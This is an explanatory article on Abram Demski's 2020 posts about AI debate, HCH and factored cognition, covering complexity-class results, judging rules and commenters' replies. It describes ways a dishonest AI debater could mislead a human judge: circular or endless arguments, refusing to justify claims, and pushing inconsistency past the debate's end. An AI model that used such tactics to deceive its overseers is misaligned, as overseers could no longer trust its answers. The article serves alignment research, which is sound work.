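# Abram Demski on AI debate, HCH and factored cognition

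## Background: debate, HCH and factored cognition

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems to answer questions when their trainers cannot check the answers. In training with human feedback, a person rates the system's outputs, and the training process makes highly rated outputs more likely. This normally works only if the person can do the task or at least tell success from failure. It fails for long reports on public policy or scientific experiments, which the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses as introductory examples. A person who does not understand the science can only reward a report for looking right.

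Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by this difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are beyond the person's ability but easy to judge. In harder cases, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, and criticisms of the answer may have flaws of their own. They proposed debate for these harder cases. Paul Christiano also devised amplification, a second proposal for the same problem. Research on debate continues, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

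Abram Demski is a researcher on the theory of rational agents. In 2020 he wrote three posts on debate and HCH: *Relating HCH and Logical Induction* on 16 June, *How should AI debate be judged?* on 15 July and, later in the year, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He opened the July post by warning that he had not thought much about debate and "may be missing basic things". Several people who had worked on the proposals replied in the comments.

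### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has two AI players and a human judge. Both players see a question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each player is trained to win as often as possible. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

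Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one player sees nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither player lists the general merits of the two places. A player who switches to a new answer halfway through, such as Hawaii, loses, because switching concedes that the old answer could not be defended.

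A debate therefore follows one path through a very large tree of possible points and counterpoints. The judge could never read the whole tree, but if both players choose their best available move at every turn, the path they take is evidence about the rest. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but can count the score once two champions have finished the game.

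Whether the method produces honest answers depends on its equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues based their case on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hoped that, if the claim holds, both players try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, and that self-play (training a system against copies of itself) can come close to such an equilibrium. They treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

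The hope is that a model trained on the verdicts of many debates will learn to give correct answers. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, stressed this in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. She said a single transcript in which one side appears to win is weak evidence, because the losing side may have failed to raise the relevant criticisms. After enough training, the developers can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate. They also don't need to pay a human to judge every round, since they can train a second model to predict the human's verdicts.

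The 2018 paper included one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could reveal only real pixels, so the experiment doesn't show how well debate works when players argue in sentences, which can be false.

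### Adding a list of numbers

Demski's July post discusses an example of how a weak judge could settle a question far beyond its own ability. Suppose the judge can add two numbers but no more, and wants the sum of a longer list, such as 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, which adds up to 31.

A dishonest player claims that the sum is 33 and supports this by giving 9 as the sum of the first four numbers and 24 as the sum of the last four. The judge can confirm that 9 and 24 make 33. The opponent, who knows the true sums, challenges the 24. The dishonest player defends it by splitting it into 14 for the pair 5 and 9, and 10 for the pair 2 and 6, which again add up to the disputed total. The opponent challenges the 10. Only two numbers remain, so the judge adds 2 and 6, gets 8, and rules against the dishonest player.

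No other split would have hidden the lie. If the two parts don't add up to the disputed total, the judge sees the mistake immediately. If they add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent can point to it. An honest player who says 31 is safe, because every challenge leads down to a pair of numbers that add up to the sum the player gave.

Eight numbers take three steps, because each challenge halves the disputed part of the list. A list of N numbers takes about log₂ N steps, so a million numbers take about twenty. The judge can check so little because they trust claims that go unchallenged. They never add the first four numbers, and accept the 9 because the opponent, who wanted to win, did not challenge it. Demski's July post is largely about how this reasoning can fail when the players have no incentive to offer the splits.

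### Debate and the complexity classes

Irving and colleagues described the power of debate in the terms of complexity theory, which groups problems by the resources that a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. Four classes come up repeatedly in the exchanges with Demski:

- P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
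- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps can grow as fast as 2 raised to a polynomial in the input's length.

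Each class contains the ones before it. The travelling salesman problem shows the difference between the first two. Finding a route shorter than a given length may require an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its distances.

The analogy replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. Alone, H can solve problems in P. If one player first supplies a statement x for H to check, the answer to a question q is yes when H(q, x) accepts for some x, which gives NP. If a second player may reply with y, the answer is yes when there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Any problem in PSPACE can be written as a polynomially long alternation of this kind, which a debate can play out. Irving and colleagues concluded that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with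 which optimal play gives the right answer.

They applied the halving trick from the number list to counting the primes below 2ⁿ. The 2ⁿ candidates are far too many for the judge to examine, but n rounds of halving narrow the dispute to one number, which the judge can test in polynomial time.

The honest player, though, has to know the correct count for each half, and the theorem places no limit on how much computing that takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identified this as a weakness of the original framework, which assumed the honest strategy could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. Irving and colleagues had called the original complexity results "analogies only".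 Human judges make errors, unlike the algorithm that represents the judge in those results, and this difference matters a good deal in Demski's third post.

### Amplification and HCH

Amplification relies on cooperation rather than competition. In the version Barnes described to Filan, developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does a larger task by handing parts of it to the model and combining the results. The developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, the person uses the second model to do a still larger task, and the cycle repeats.

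The process aims at an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A human receives a question and may ask copies of the same human subquestions, each copy may do the same, and so on without limit. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, builds up to HCH from a more modest version, in which a worker has fifteen minutes for a task and may delegate to other workers, up to some total number of calls. Removing the limit on calls gives HCH. In Ought's example, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5019 can ask others for 300 times 5019, 50 times 5019 and so on, then add the replies to get 1,761,669.

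The number list fits the same pattern. The human at the top asks one copy for the sum of the first half and another for the sum of the second half, and each of those copies asks two more. Seven humans, each doing one addition, get the total, 31.

The case for trusting HCH is that every part of it is a human trying to give a helpful answer. Ought noted two reasons for caution. First, a mistake by the human at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and a mistake lower down can spread upwards when the humans who receive it are careless. Second, the computation as a whole could go wrong without any single human doing anything that looks wrong up close, and nobody would be able to see it.

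### Factored cognition

Debate and HCH use the same kind of tree. HCH needs all seven humans to sum the list, while the debate about the false claim of 33 covered only three of the tree's seven positions: the whole list, its second half, and the final pair. Barnes described debate as a way to verify properties of a whole tree by following one path down it.

In a comment on Demski's July post, Christiano wrote that debate and HCH "seem equivalent" in the limit. An HCH whose humans have a given number of minutes can easily work out the equilibrium of a debate whose judge has the same amount of time. A human with that much time can also judge a debate about what the HCH would do.

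Both proposals therefore rely on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into parts small enough for a human to handle one at a time. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, distinguished two versions of this hypothesis.

In the strong version, a human facing any question can either answer it correctly or find a way to split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into a correct answer.

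The weak version requires only that a suitable tree of subquestions exists for every question that has a correct answer. The human can verify the answers at the tree's end points directly, and can verify every other answer by assuming that the subanswers below it are right. Shah added the condition that the human never approves an incorrect answer when given correct subanswers.

Checking the steps of an argument can be much easier than finding them, as with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A patient schoolchild can check each step, but few would think to ask the question the proof depends on, whether any finite collection of primes can be used to construct a new one. The difference is hard to see in the number list example because splitting a list in half is an obvious thing to try.

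According to Shah, HCH needs the strong version to serve as a standard for good answers, and amplification needs it too, because in both a human splits up the question. Debate needs only the weak version, since the players present the tree and the judge just checks it. But debate also needs players powerful enough to find the whole tree or, equivalently, a training process that reaches the game's equilibrium. Shah allowed that the weak version might imply the strong one, because a human with HCH's resources could search through possible trees until they found a good one. Whether this implication holds depends on how much computation one allows.

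Even the weak version is a demanding assumption. Real debates have limited length, so they need trees of limited depth, and Shah thought that presumably not every question has such a tree. Barnes described a kind of knowledge that seems impossible to split. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data. If the model defends an answer on those grounds, the judge has no obvious way to check the claim except by going through the data, which isn't possible every time such a question comes up. Demski was unsure about factored cognition for his own reasons, and in his third post he looked for a defence of debate that does not require it.

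## What HCH can compute, and what Demski thinks it lacks

Complexity theory gives one way to measure how far a proposal could extend a human's abilities. Irving and colleagues had used it to analyze debate. In July 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applied it to HCH and several other proposals, and showed that HCH can in principle solve problems that debate probably cannot. His proofs assume that every human in the tree follows a suitable strategy. Demski's post on HCH, from a month earlier, was about how a reasoner could learn such a strategy.

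### What it means to access a complexity class

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) assumed that the human can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, and that the training process and the resulting models can be arbitrarily powerful. Hubinger also assumed that the human can consult the model during training, and that each answer takes the human only one step.

A proposal accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimally trained model answers correctly. If *l* is the set of inputs whose right answer is "yes", an optimal model M must answer "yes" to an input x exactly when x is in *l*.

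The human doesn't need to be able to check the model's answer. If the human could rely only on direct checking, the result would be NP. One commenter said the point of the definition is to let us trust the model as long as we trust that training has reached the optimum. The definition requires only that a good strategy exists for each problem, and the strategy can differ between problems. It doesn't specify how the human would find that strategy.

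### Why short debates stop at PSPACE

Debate reaches PSPACE because the players' turns can correspond to a long alternating series of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues also applied the halving trick from the number list to a disagreement about the result of a very long simulation. In each round, Alice gives the simulation's state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch and Bob says which half contains the error, until one step is left for the judge to check.

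Alice has to write down the simulation's whole state in every round. She can do this for a problem in PSPACE, because the simulation needs only polynomial memory. A computation that runs for exponentially many steps may also use exponential memory, which would make its state too long to write in a debate.

A cleverer form of short debate wouldn't avoid this limit. Short debate can be modeled as a machine whose computation branches. At some branching points, the machine accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance, which corresponds to the turn of a player arguing for "yes". At others, it accepts only if all branches do, which corresponds to the turn of an opponent arguing for "no". *Alternation*, a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, proved that, given polynomial time, such machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

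One half of their proof explains the limit on debate. An ordinary computer can explore the branches one at a time, storing only its current position and the path that led there. It could likewise find the winner of an optimally played debate by trying every possible exchange in turn and reusing its memory. This would take exponential time but only polynomial memory, because each exchange is short. The paper long predates AI debate, but the theorem applies directly if the judge runs in polynomial time and the players make polynomially many short statements.

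Chandra and colleagues also proved that alternating machines with polynomial *memory*, but no such limit on time, solve exactly the problems in EXP. This second result is more relevant to HCH because each human reads only a short question, but the tree can be extremely deep.

### How weak HCH gets to EXP

In Hubinger's proofs, the humans in HCH simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a small number of internal states. At each step, fixed rules use the current state and the symbol under the head to determine what the machine writes, where the head moves and which state comes next.

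In the first proof, each human carries out one step of the machine's computation. The question contains the original problem, the machine's state and its entire tape. The human applies the machine's rules once. If the machine has then stopped, the human reports the result. Otherwise, the human sends the updated description to another copy and passes back the reply. An optimally trained model gives the same answer as the human would with the model's help, so the correct result reaches the first human. But weak HCH allows only short questions, so the tape must stay short too, which limits the method to PSPACE.

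On 22 July Hubinger published a second proof, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, and thanked Sam Eisenstat for help with part of it. Here no human ever writes down the tape. There are four kinds of question:

- **The original problem.** The human calculates an upper limit on the machine's running time and asks for its state at that step. The machine has stopped by then, so its state gives the answer.
- **The state and the symbol under the head at step i.** The human asks for the same two things at step i − 1, and for the symbols in the cells to the left and right of the head. The rules then give the new state, the head's new position and the symbol there.
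- **The symbol j cells away from the head at step i.** The human asks for the state and head symbol at step i − 1 and works out how the head moved. If the head was on the cell in question, the rules determine what the machine wrote there. If not, the cell hasn't changed, and the human asks what it contained at step i − 1.
- **Anything about step 0.** The human answers directly, because the starting position is known.

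Suppose the machine runs for a million steps. The human who receives the question about step 1,000,000 asks three short questions about step 999,999, and the recursion continues back to step 0. The tape may be a million cells long, but each question concerns at most one cell besides the state. Any step number below 2²⁰, slightly more than a million, fits in 20 binary digits. In general, a polynomial number of digits can number exponentially many steps. The distance j also stays small enough to write, because it changes by at most one with each step back. Every question is about an earlier step than the one that prompted it, which rules out circular arguments.

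A commenter on Hubinger's first post had sketched a similar proof, using questions such as whether a given cell has a given value at a given time. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing his own version, and agreed that he had understated what amplification could do. Chandra and colleagues had earlier used a similar method for alternating machines, in a proof that also keeps track of only a step number, a position and a symbol.

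A debate can't use this recursion. It would have to follow one path from step 1,000,000 back towards step 0, which could take a million turns. Repeated halving would shorten the path, but a player would again have to state the whole tape. Irving and colleagues had expected debate and amplification to have similar capabilities because PSPACE describes both games of polynomial length and recursion of polynomial depth. The HCH in Hubinger's proof is exponentially deep, so that comparison doesn't apply to it.

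### The list of proposals

In strong HCH, questions and answers can include pointers, which are short references to texts of any size. The human can then represent the Turing machine's tape as two chains of pointers, one on each side of the head, and carry out a step without reading the rest of the tape. This removes the limit on memory, so strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that some computer can settle in a finite time, however long.

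Hubinger's list also covers other training methods. In approval-based amplification, the human scores the model's answers instead of providing answers for it to imitate. Recursive reward modelling trains a second model to predict the scores of a human who has AI help. In market making, one model predicts what the human will conclude, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Cross-examination extends debate by letting one player question a copy of the other that can't see the answers already given.

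| Class | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling; market making |
| NEXP (a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time) | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification with strong HCH; market making with pointers |

The table gives lower bounds at optimal training, so a proposal might solve harder problems than the table shows. For ordinary debate, the theorem on alternating machines adds an upper bound. Weak HCH would have an upper bound of EXP if every question had to stay within one fixed polynomial length, because a computer could then fill in a table of all possible questions and answers in exponential time. Demski later argued that his own version of debate reaches only NP.

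### What the results say about real systems

One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that such results are bad news. These proposals would solve problems outside P at equilibrium, but the commenter reasoned that nobody can build a machine that solves such problems, so nobody can build a system that reaches the equilibrium. The safety arguments for the proposals are about equilibrium behaviour, so they don't establish that any real system would be safe.

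The commenter had read the classes literally and thought that AI might offer no more than a polynomial speedup over humans. Shah replied that P was only a stand-in for what the human can do. On that reading, the first premise is that nobody can build a machine that solves problems the human can't, which is much less plausible. Shah added that people don't literally match P either. A person can solve a small puzzle from a family that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that task is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, while a person has a fixed amount of time and memory.

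Hubinger also regarded the proofs as "something like analogies", which help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that an argument about equilibrium doesn't automatically apply to a trained model, but didn't think this counted against the proposals. He thought researchers needed to find guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

Shah's reply weakens the claim that the equilibria are impossible to build. But the commenter's conclusion about safety requires only that real training fall short of optimal play, which Shah and Hubinger both expected. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged the same problem in 2018. They hoped that players near the equilibrium would still try to be honest and would merely miss some arguments, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

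Shah still saw some value in the proofs. He compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions, which made him more confident in the algorithm even when those conditions don't hold. He found Hubinger's less persuasive than the original proof for debate, because he didn't expect real systems to work by simulating Turing machines. The debate proof is about narrowing down a disagreement, which is close to the reason for expecting honesty to win in practice.

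Later work made the theory fit human judges more closely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. Brown-Cohen (2024) illustrated this in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* with a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Many steps in the review need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has clear flaws. One AI writes out the entire review, including its predictions of what a human would decide at each step. The other AI points to one step it considers wrong, and the human checks only that step.

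This assumes that the first AI can write out the work in steps a human can judge. But an AI may rely on a rule of thumb of the kind Barnes described, and a version that a human could check might be far too long to write out. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, makes a similar objection and adds that the method needs the human's judgements to be correct and unbiased. Brown-Cohen's post adds a second oracle to represent what the AI knows and the human doesn't. The players can then break a difficult step into smaller ones, but this allows obfuscated arguments, in which both players know some step is wrong but neither can tell which.

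In June 2025 Irving used complexity theory to explain why debate needs two competing players. His post, *The need to relativise in debate*, starts from a theorem that a single powerful AI could convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The checker needs only to ask questions and make random choices. But the proof doesn't *relativise*, meaning that it can fail when the AI and the checker have access to the same oracle. Katz, in *Lecture on Relativization*, uses this theorem as an example of a result whose proof doesn't relativise.

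The proof works by rewriting the problem as equations and testing them at values that have no meaning in the original problem. Irving argued that this doesn't work with a human judge, because people can answer questions about a situation, but nobody can rewrite a person's judgement as an equation and evaluate it at a meaningless point. Two competing debaters avoid this difficulty because they can take the same alternating turns whatever oracle the judge consults. Irving described the requirement to relativise as a heuristic, necessary but not sufficient for a result to be relevant to safety. He was less interested in the protocols that use pointers to go beyond NEXP, and called them "very silly" because no computer has unlimited internal memory.

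### HCH as a snapshot of a learner

In Hubinger's proofs, the human knows which machine solves the problem and how to divide its run into questions. Someone answering a question about economic policy has no such procedure to follow. Demski wrote in *Relating HCH and Logical Induction* that "being the human in HCH is hard", because people don't automatically know how to approach every question and can learn to do it better.

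He compared HCH with a theory that does include learning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet had time to prove or disprove. The paper's algorithm works like a betting market. Simple programs act as traders, the market prices serve as probabilities, and traders whose bets do well gain influence. The prices must meet the *logical induction criterion*, which requires, roughly, that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

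To connect the two, Demski described HCH as a human with access to a *bounded reflective oracle*. A reflective oracle can return the output of any computation, including one that consults the oracle. An unbounded oracle is too powerful to represent a realistic HCH, since it would give the output of a computation however large. The bounded version limits the running time of each computation and the total number of calls, much like the modest version of HCH that Ought described. Hubinger's recursion needs exponentially many calls, so an HCH with a small budget of calls couldn't carry it out.

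Demski then considered a form of logical induction that uses such an oracle. Each trader is a strategy for answering questions and can consult the market's answers. Some traders mostly accept those answers and make small corrections, while others start from scratch. The market begins with an arbitrary mixture of strategies. As it receives feedback on some of its answers, it gives more weight to the strategies that did well.

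On any one day, this market resembles HCH because it answers a question by asking itself other questions. But it can learn better ways to do so from one day to the next, whereas HCH repeats the strategy of one person at one moment. Demski calls HCH a "freeze-frame" of the learning process, in which the whole tree of consultations counts as a single moment of thought.

The difference affects the reasons for trusting each system. A logical inductor provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. Loosely, if it learned that its later self would be confident of a statement, it would consider the statement probably true. Demski noted that HCH has no similar guarantee. It has no later, better version to trust, since a human consulting HCH is HCH again. One can approach HCH in stages, starting with a human who consults one other human, in the hope that some argument would justify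 trusting each stage. Demski suggested that logical induction might describe how to keep improving after reaching HCH.

HCH does have the practical advantage of requiring only the ability to ask a person questions and get answers. The market approach needs information about how the person's beliefs are structured, and Demski did not know how to define it for a human. He was also unsure whether the analogy was useful. He hoped someone would find a form of amplification that learns to use its resources better over time, and he wondered whether a guarantee of trust might follow from assuming that people eventually notice and correct any exploitable inconsistency in their answers.

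A commenter replied that HCH improves predictions through deliberation, while logical induction improves them through trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it selects for whatever the test rewards. Some of the programs competing in logical induction might have goals of their own, and could do harm a limited number of times before the long-run guarantees took effect. Deliberation can preserve the original person's preferences, and a sufficiently strong deliberator might keep such internal competition under control. Its disadvantage, according to the commenter, is that nobody knows whether it works.

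Demski thought this division was too sharp. Weighing several hypotheses by Bayes' rule would count as trial and error under it, but is also part of good deliberation. He distinguished the algorithm from the criterion. The algorithm does run many programs without first identifying which ones it needs, and he agreed that it is "pretty unhelpful" as a design for an AI system. But he regarded the criterion as a theory of what makes it rational to revise beliefs over time. He added that it provides a setting for proving a version of the commenter's claim that a strong deliberator can control the competition within it.

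This answers the charge that logical induction is only trial and error, but it doesn't make the algorithm safe to build, because programs with their own goals could do harm before the guarantees take effect. Demski didn't dispute that part of the objection.

Another comment raised a doubt about whether a trader could consult the market it belongs to, since a bounded oracle can report only on computations that use smaller oracles. Demski did not reply. If the doubt is correct, a trader could at most consult a smaller version of the market, and a single day would correspond to an HCH cut off at some depth. The market would still learn from feedback, which HCH can't do.

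## How a human should judge a debate

In the number-list example, the judge trusts claims that nobody challenges. Real judges may not, and Demski's July post is about what instructions would make them do so. He granted that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but doubted that the judge's verdicts would train the players to be honest.

According to Demski, a good judging rule makes truthful play the equilibrium. It must also reward progress toward that equilibrium, or the players may never reach it in training. And human judges must be able to follow the rule in practice, both early in training, when the players argue badly, and late, when they argue well.

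### Voting for the more believable answer

The simplest instruction is to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true. Demski wanted this rule to work, but he thought it failed whether judges trust or distrust the players.

Suppose one player says the list adds up to 31 and splits this into 9 and 22, while the other says 33 and splits it into 9 and 24. Both splits add up, so a judge who trusts neither player learns almost nothing from them. If the debate gets down to the last pair, the judge can see that 2 and 6 make 8, not 10, as the second player claimed. This proves the second player said something false. It doesn't prove the total is 31, because the first player, if untrained, is probably wrong too. The judge therefore has little reason to reward whoever exposed the error, and the players have little reason to learn to split sums. More training wouldn't help if the judge stayed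 distrustful, since even a perfectly played debate contains only a few sums the judge can check.

A trusting judge has the opposite problem. Demski understood debate as a game in which the first player picks the best answer and the second has to defend something worse. A judge who knows the players are good at this game will believe the first player and dismiss the second player's objections as lies. The first player then has no incentive to stay honest. The judge might treat even a proven falsehood as a slip that doesn't affect the answer. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he wanted to see an argument for that.

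In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, defended honest voting. Kosoy argued that developers could make up for the weak early feedback by first training the system on human debates, or by giving it other data from which to predict the judge. Kosoy was also considering a different game, in which the questions are yes-or-no and each player is assigned a side in advance, so the judge can't infer who is lying from who answered first. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his problem, but he relayed an objection from Misha Yagudin that complex questions often have answers like "it depends", so a debate between "yes" and "no" may turn into a dispute about what the question means.

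If the players choose their own answers, something has to stop them from choosing the same one, because then there would be nothing to judge. Both players are normally the same neural network, so they could agree long before their answers are any good. Shah suggested sampling new answers whenever they match, or rewarding variety at first and gradually removing that reward. Demski thought some version of this would probably work.

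Demski also described a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, which he thought solved the problem completely. Each side defends a different claim and criticises the other's defence, and the judge decides which side did better. The two claims can be about unrelated subjects. This trains a system to defend claims rather than answer questions, so users have to rephrase their questions as claims. To get a weather forecast, they would ask the system to defend the claim that it will convince them of the first forecast it mentions.

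Shah replied that two answers to the same question are still easier to compare. Kosoy noted that with separate questions, a judge may get used to giving high marks as the answers improve and stop examining the arguments. Assigning sides reduces this risk, because the judge can't know in advance whether "yes" or "no" is right.

### Claims that nobody has proved

Demski's second rule comes from high-school debating. A statement counts as true if nobody opposes it and false if somebody refutes it, unless somebody then refutes the refutation. Under this rule, the player who claims 33 can wait until the last turn to say that the second half of the list adds up to 24. The opponent has no turn left, so the statement counts as true. Demski quickly dismissed the rule because it favors whoever speaks last.

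His third rule is that the first player to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If neither player says anything false, the judge votes honestly. Demski based the rule on the holiday example, in which Alice loses by switching to Hawaii. At first he thought the rule would train players to stay honest for longer and longer.

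Demski changed his mind after working through an invented debate about the total of a list of numbers. The first player gives a total and refuses to explain it. The second gives a different total and supports it with a sum for each half of the list. The first player calls this a lie but doesn't point to an error. The judge can't verify that either player has said anything false, so falls back on an honest vote, which favours the first player because first players are usually right. Each extra claim gives the opponent something to attack, so a player's best strategy is to justify nothing.

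Christiano answered with a rule under which the judge's trust in unchallenged claims depends on how many turns remain. If no turns remain, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 turns remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each player could have defended every statement in a further debate of length N. So an unchallenged answer of 24 for half the list is good evidence only if the opponent still had time to narrow the dispute to a pair of numbers. Staying silent is also no longer an advantage, because a player who gives a justification beats one who neither gives a justification nor challenges the opponent's.

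Demski asked what happens when a player does challenge a claim. Christiano referred him to the rules that OpenAI used with human debaters in late 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these rules. In each round, both players support their positions with two to four short claims and object to parts of the other's argument. A player can accept an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. The number of rounds is limited, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

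The OpenAI team had adopted this structure because free-form debates went much as Demski feared. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. Even very smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer. The team wanted judges to be over 90% accurate after spending at most ten minutes. These results support Demski's claim that debate doesn't automatically give debaters an incentive to justify their answers, though they come from human debaters and a small set of physics questions.

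Some of Demski's doubts about trust remained. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that exactly one player was trying to be helpful and truthful. Christiano acknowledged that his own assumption about unchallenged claims would be wrong early in training, and that even at the end, the lack of a challenge would show only that neither player expected to gain much from one. He said that what to infer when two answers can both survive a debate of length N was "basically the open research question".

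Demski also asked why the players should know how long the debate will last. On the last turn they can make claims that nobody has time to criticise, and on the turn before, claims that nobody can refute in one step. He suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after each turn, so that every statement faces the same expected scrutiny. Christiano preferred a known limit. In his view, the judge shouldn't accept "X because Y and Z" at the end of a debate unless Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. His rule depends on a known limit because the judge can't decide how much to trust an unchallenged claim without knowing how much time was left to challenge it.

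### Circular and endless arguments

After reading the OpenAI rules, Demski thought debate could meet all his concerns if it gave up its connection to factored cognition. Christiano replied that he mostly cared about the more ambitious version. Demski still worried that the players' arguments might not get simpler as a debate goes on. With the number list they do, because each split produces shorter lists and the debate must soon reach a pair.

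A debater can avoid making a checkable claim by arguing in a circle. Comments on *AI safety via market making* include an example in which 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. The opponent can easily expose a circle this small, but not one that takes longer to go round than the debate lasts.

An argument can also go on forever without repeating itself. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski imagined a player who says that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, and 3 is one more than 2. The player can defend 2 + 3 = 6 in the same way, by claiming that 2 + 4 is 7. Each claim follows from the next, and none is simple enough to settle the argument. A judge would see through this example, but might not if the claims were about economics or physics.

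If HCH can answer a question through a tree of subquestions, an honest player can use that tree as an argument, and any trust in HCH would carry over to debate. That trust would not carry over if a dishonest player could draw the debate into a circular or endless argument instead.

HCH can also reason in circles. A commenter described a human who has to add 100 and 100 and asks a second human for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100, and the third runs out of budget and guesses 150. A larger budget doesn't help if the humans keep splitting the question this way. Debate at least shows the judge a whole path through the argument, so a player can point out a short loop.

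Christiano thought his rule already made circular arguments unattractive. A judge who reaches the end of one is still very uncertain about the last claim, and so should also be uncertain about everything that depends on it.

OpenAI's later rules added a more direct remedy, which Barnes and Christiano call recursion payments in *Debate update*. After each round, the players say whether they will give up a little of their score to continue the debate on a claim of their choice. If only one is willing, that player chooses the claim. If both are, one of them, picked at random, chooses. If neither is, the debate ends.

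The payments work because the judge doesn't trust a claim that the players disagree about. An honest player whose argument leads to something checkable can keep paying until the debate reaches it. Against a circular argument, the honest player gives a different answer and pays nothing. The dishonest player can then either stop, in which case the judge ignores the disputed claim, or keep paying without ever reaching a claim that wins. An endless argument likewise loses to an answer with a finite argument and draws with an answer that has no support.

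Demski still had a doubt about the new rules. The analysis of them showed only that players would give answers that no rival could beat within the length of the debate. Such answers could still rest on arguments that never end. Barnes agreed that this was a concern, but only for some questions. If any answer has an argument tree that reaches checkable claims within the debate's length, it will beat all the answers that don't. Honesty loses its advantage when the players know something that no argument short enough for the debate can explain to a human.

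### Two kinds of honesty

Barnes's reply describes what happens when both players are already good at finding and attacking arguments. Demski was also worried about how training would get them there. In the same comments, he distinguished two kinds of honesty:

- A statement is **a-honest** if no immediate reply, itself a-honest, would make the judge stop believing it.
- A statement is **b-honest** if the judge would still believe it at the end of a whole debate in which the replies are b-honest.

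Demski thought a-honesty could grow from a small initial advantage. If true objections are slightly easier to find than false ones, players who open with a false statement tend to lose to the next reply, so opening statements become more honest. The same pressure then makes the first replies more honest, then the replies to those, and so on.

Demski saw no such starting point for b-honesty. Whether an opening statement survives the whole debate depends on every later turn, so the judge can't trust it until the later turns are mostly honest too. Before then, players can learn to push the inconsistency in their arguments past the point where the debate stops. The judge has little reason to believe either player, which weakens the training signal further. He thought this was why judges needed to be told to assume that one player was honest.

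A judge who can rely only on a-honesty can settle fewer questions. For example, one reply can point out a wrong distance in a player's proposed route for the travelling salesman problem, but no single reply can show that a player's sum of a million numbers is wrong.

Demski suggested that developers could extend the range by training the players until they were a-honest, freezing that version, and letting the judge consult it while they trained the next. The judge could then verify more statements and recognise subtler objections. A commenter had said that letting the judge consult smaller debates amounts to trusting claims lower in the tree. Demski replied that in his version the judge would trust only a system that had already become a-honest. He admitted that he had no training procedure that would achieve even a-honesty.

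### Obfuscated arguments

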